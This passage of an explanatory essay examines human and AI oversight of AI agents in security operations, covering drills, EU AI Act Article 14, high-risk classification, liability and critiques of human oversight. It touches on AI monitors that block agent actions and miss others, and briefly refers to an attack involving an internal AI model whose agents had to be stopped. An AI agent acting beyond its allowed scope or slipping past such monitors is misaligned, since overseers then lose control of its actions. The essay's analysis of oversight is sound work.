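Their remedies include regular work without AI, rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks, and enforced breaks. They would also keep oversight of an agent away from anyone who benefits when its output is approved. A security team could combine several of these ideas in drills, where analysts might investigate a day's alerts by hand, practise stopping a run, or receive a test page at three in the morning. The team could also show staff the evidence from 27 June without the outcome and ask whether they would let the run continue.

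The case for drills rests mainly on the inference that practice should help if skills fade without use. Mitchell and colleagues offer proposals but test none of them. OpenAI's staff responded much faster in September than in July, which had in effect served as a drill, but the company had also installed new monitors by then, so practice can't explain all of the improvement. Drills also take analysts away from real alerts. A team can find out whether they are worth the time by recording how long people take to stop a test run and how many planted attacks they miss when the AI is switched off.

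## Do law and responsibility require a person?

A company whose analysts miss most planted attacks in a drill might still keep them at the dashboard because it believes the law requires a person there. The closest EU rule to such a requirement is Article 14 of the AI Act, but it covers only systems the Act treats as high-risk, which most security tools probably aren't.

### What does Article 14 require?

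The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An overseer must be able to do five things. The second column gives invented examples for somebody overseeing an AI agent:

| The overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | Knowing which of the agent's actions the AI monitor never checks |
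| Stay aware of automation bias | Questioning an AI-written summary that calls an alert harmless |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether "blocked" means that one command failed or that the whole run stopped |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Restoring a file that the agent deleted |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halting the agent without leaving a database half moved |

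An analyst who knows about automation bias can still accept a wrong verdict, so awareness of it may not help much. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) similarly argues that Article 14 anticipates this failure but cannot prevent it.

The Act requires the provider, which develops the system, to build in oversight measures or specify ones for the deployer, which uses the system, to adopt. The deployer must assign oversight to trained people with the authority they need to do it. The measures must also suit the system's risks and autonomy, so a company can't cite a system's autonomy as a reason to oversee it less.

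For most systems, Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exemptions from this rule for uses such as policing and border control. Lawmakers wrote the rule for only this one use, which suggests that they didn't mean Article 14 to require approval everywhere.

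None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. For AI in products that already face safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, the date has moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

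The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that the Act will apply to systems on the list of sensitive uses that were already in use before December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An agent whose maker replaces its underlying model every few months could soon lose this exemption, if a new model counts as a significant change.

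### Are security tools high-risk?

Critical infrastructure seems to be the entry on the list most relevant to a SOC. It covers cloud services and data centres as well as road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity. An AI system is high-risk under this entry only if a member state has designated the operator as critical and the system is a "safety component", meaning that it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm.

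Recital 55, part of the Act's preamble, excludes components whose sole purpose is cybersecurity. The European Commission's examples include a honeypot (a decoy that lures attackers) and a tool that helps detect unauthorised access. Another Commission example is a system that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks for suspicious activity and alerts security staff. McCann FitzGerald lists this system as not high-risk, and the description fits an ordinary SOC tool.

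By contrast, the draft guidelines classify AI as high-risk when it looks for anomalies in the grid's operating data to support decisions about power loads or shutdowns. Such AI may put alerts on a screen, like a tool that protects a network from intruders, but its purpose is to protect the physical grid.

A monitor that watches an organisation's own agents is harder to classify. Suppose an agent runs the pumps at a waterworks, and an AI monitor blocks any command that would burst a pipe. Because the monitor prevents physical damage, it could well be a safety component, even if the same product also looks for intruders. A mechanical pressure-relief valve would count against this classification, because the Commission also considers whether a backup could prevent the harm. If the monitor were high-risk, Article 14 would require people to be able to oversee it as well as the agent.

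The exclusion in Recital 55 also applies only to critical infrastructure. The European Commission says that AI used for cybersecurity in a regulated product, such as a medical device, can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property. The system is then high-risk if the product must also undergo a third-party conformity assessment, an outside check that it meets the safety rules.

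These guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But the recital's wording is clear enough that a company would struggle to argue that Article 14 requires it to staff an ordinary SOC dashboard.

The agent a SOC watches is more likely to be high-risk than the AI that monitors it. An agent that screens job applications is one example. If a second AI checks its rankings and the two together influence who gets an interview, the Commission would treat them as one high-risk system. Adding a human reviewer wouldn't change the classification, since the law requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Even a general-purpose agent could be high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses.

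### Would an AI monitor with a person behind it be enough?

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reads Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, but not that a person be present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) treats human oversight as a form of being on the loop. On this view, a person in the loop who approves everything provides no meaningful oversight, and a person on the loop who can actually monitor the system and intervene may do better.

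If these readings are right, an AI monitor that checks every action and alerts a person could be part of a lawful arrangement. It might comply better than repeated permission prompts, given how the testers in Anthropic's experiment answered theirs. But the person would still need enough information to understand the alert, the authority to act on it and a working control. A manager who receives a monthly report of blocked commands would not have these.

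*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that any arrangement can fully meet the requirements, because Article 14 assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse what it does. An AI monitor makes an agent easier to follow by picking out a few actions worth reviewing, though it can't show people what it has missed. It doesn't make the agent's actions easier to reverse. For example, nobody can recall a payment once a thief has withdrawn the money.

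*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests that agents may need continuous monitoring, review after the fact and a way to intervene while an action is under way. A person might have to confirm an irreversible action before the agent takes it. In the meantime, the software would work out which steps depend on that action and continue with the others. For example, an agent closing a former employee's accounts could cancel the building pass while it waited for permission to erase the mailbox.

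*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people should oversee an agent before it acts, alongside other layers of oversight. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed already did this by restricting an agent's access and planning its tasks.

All of this is scholarly opinion. The Commission has promised further guidelines on how to meet the requirements, and Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guide called *Human oversight guideline*. An AI monitor backed by a well-informed person seems compatible with the text of Article 14, but companies can't yet be certain that regulators will agree.

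A regulator would also have to check that the oversight works. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* says a regulator is no better than a client at verifying that a person can override a system. That seems too pessimistic, because a regulator could use the same drills and planted attacks that security teams use.

Data protection law may require more when an automated decision seriously affects someone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* interprets this as calling for a person in the loop. The restriction would be an issue for an agent that dismissed an employee over a security alert, but normally not for one that blocked a command.

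### Which other rules make someone answer?

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, these companies must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and must secure their models and the infrastructure behind them. But the duties begin only when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI says the main model behind the July attack was an internal one it never released.

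An internal model can evidently do serious damage outside the company, so this gap is large. The gap may not cover the whole attack, because about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Article 55 doesn't explicitly require a person to watch a model as it runs. But a company can't report an incident it never notices, so the duty to report gives it a reason to have some form of monitoring, by people or by AI.

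The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) separates monitoring a risk from owning it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies following the code must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company could use AI for much of the monitoring while a named executive owned the risk. The code also requires companies to give everyone who holds these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without these resources, an executive could be responsible for a risk but unable to manage it.

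People harmed by a faulty product may also be able to sue. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. The company then has to show otherwise. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that the directive also requires companies to disclose evidence. Logs of what an agent did would therefore matter in court even if nobody had read them at the time.

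The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner security agencies want more direct human control, with a person approving actions such as deleting critical records. Their guidance is more specific than Article 14 about which actions need approval, but it is advice and carries no penalty. A court could still use it in a lawsuit to decide what a careful company should have done.

### Can responsibility pass to a machine?

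The usual argument that an AI system can't be held responsible is that, after something goes wrong, people want somebody to explain the decision, compensate the victims and, if the mistake was bad enough, lose a job or a licence. An AI system can produce an explanation, but it has no money to pay and no career to lose. Switching it off may prevent further harm but wouldn't compensate anyone. Responsibility therefore has to stay with people, or with a company that a court can fine.

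This argument seems right about today's systems, but it doesn't settle which person should be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the difficulty in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). If a machine learns to behave in ways its makers could neither predict nor control, blaming them seems unfair, yet nobody else is a better candidate for blame. One reply is that a company can be responsible for choosing to use a system it can't predict, even if it couldn't have foreseen the particular accident.

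Whoever was sitting at the screen may get the blame, a problem Madeleine Clare Elish named in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but Elish argued that a human operator who takes the blame protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took this to mean the valve was shut. They made serious mistakes, but they were working from a misleading display. A SOC analyst would be in a similar position if a dashboard showed "agent stopped" when it had only sent the command to stop.

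European lawyers have raised the same concern about Article 14. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that the overseer may become a "liability sponge" for failures they could not realistically have prevented. Fink also sees a risk that relying more on human oversight will come with weaker safeguards elsewhere. For instance, a company might put off building a proper sandbox because it expects an analyst to catch whatever goes wrong.

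Elish's argument implies that people should still be held responsible, according to how much control they had. An analyst with a clear alert, time to investigate and a working stop button can fairly be blamed for ignoring the alert. If the analyst had 300 other alerts to clear that night, the manager who decided how many people to hire is more responsible.

### Is it a mistake to rely on human oversight at all?

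In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments, such as those used in decisions about benefits or bail. He found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms by giving false reassurance that somebody will catch the errors.

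Green would move the burden of proof to the institution. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency would need approval before adopting the algorithm.

Much of the evidence on coding agents supports Green. If a company had to prove that its permission prompts worked, it would struggle if its only evidence was that testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one practitioner complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is watching it.

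Green's criticism arguably applies best to rules that only put a person in the process. Article 14 also requires the provider to design the system for effective oversight and the deployer to appoint competent people with authority. This defence of the text is reasonable, but Green could answer that a law can demand effective oversight without making it possible. The EU's technical standards are already late, and until regulators test real systems, companies may meet the requirement mainly with paperwork.

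Another reply is that his evidence comes from a different kind of work. An official who sees a risk score beside a benefits claim has to decide hundreds of similar cases and often has little chance of learning which decisions were wrong. Security analysts have more chance to investigate, which is a good reason to test them separately before applying his conclusion to them.

Green's alternative also faces a practical objection. Reviewers can't anticipate everything an agent will do after they approve it, and few public bodies have the staff to examine every system closely. Somebody still has to respond when an approved agent does something unexpected. Green's proposal would let an agency keep a person on call for this if it had evidence that the arrangement worked.

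His burden of proof should apply to AI monitors as well. A company that replaces a reviewer with a monitor ought to show how many dangerous actions each catches, preferably in tests that the monitor's vendor didn't run.

### Answering for a system and watching it

The claim that someone must answer for an AI system is much easier to defend than the claim that someone must watch it in real time. Lifts once had human operators, and most now run without one, but a building's owner still answers for its lift and arranges inspections, emergency brakes and an alarm button that connects to a person.

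An AI agent is less predictable than a lift, so its owner may need to do more. How much more depends on what could go wrong before anyone would find out. If an agent edits files that have good backups, reviewing its work the next morning may be careful enough. If it can move money, the owner needs a way to stop a bad payment before it leaves, such as a person who approves large transfers or software that holds them for an hour.

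Having nobody on call is harder to justify. Suppose a high-risk agent runs overnight and its monitor raises an alert at midnight, but the only person who can stop the agent arrives at eight. That person has the power to override the agent, but it could do eight hours of damage first. Article 14 requires effective oversight for as long as a system is in use, so the company would probably need either someone who could respond sooner or a rule that paused the agent until morning.

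If an attack is too fast for people to handle and software disconnects the wrong machine, the people who decided which machines it could disconnect should answer for the mistake. They made that decision in advance, when they had time to think and could have chosen differently.
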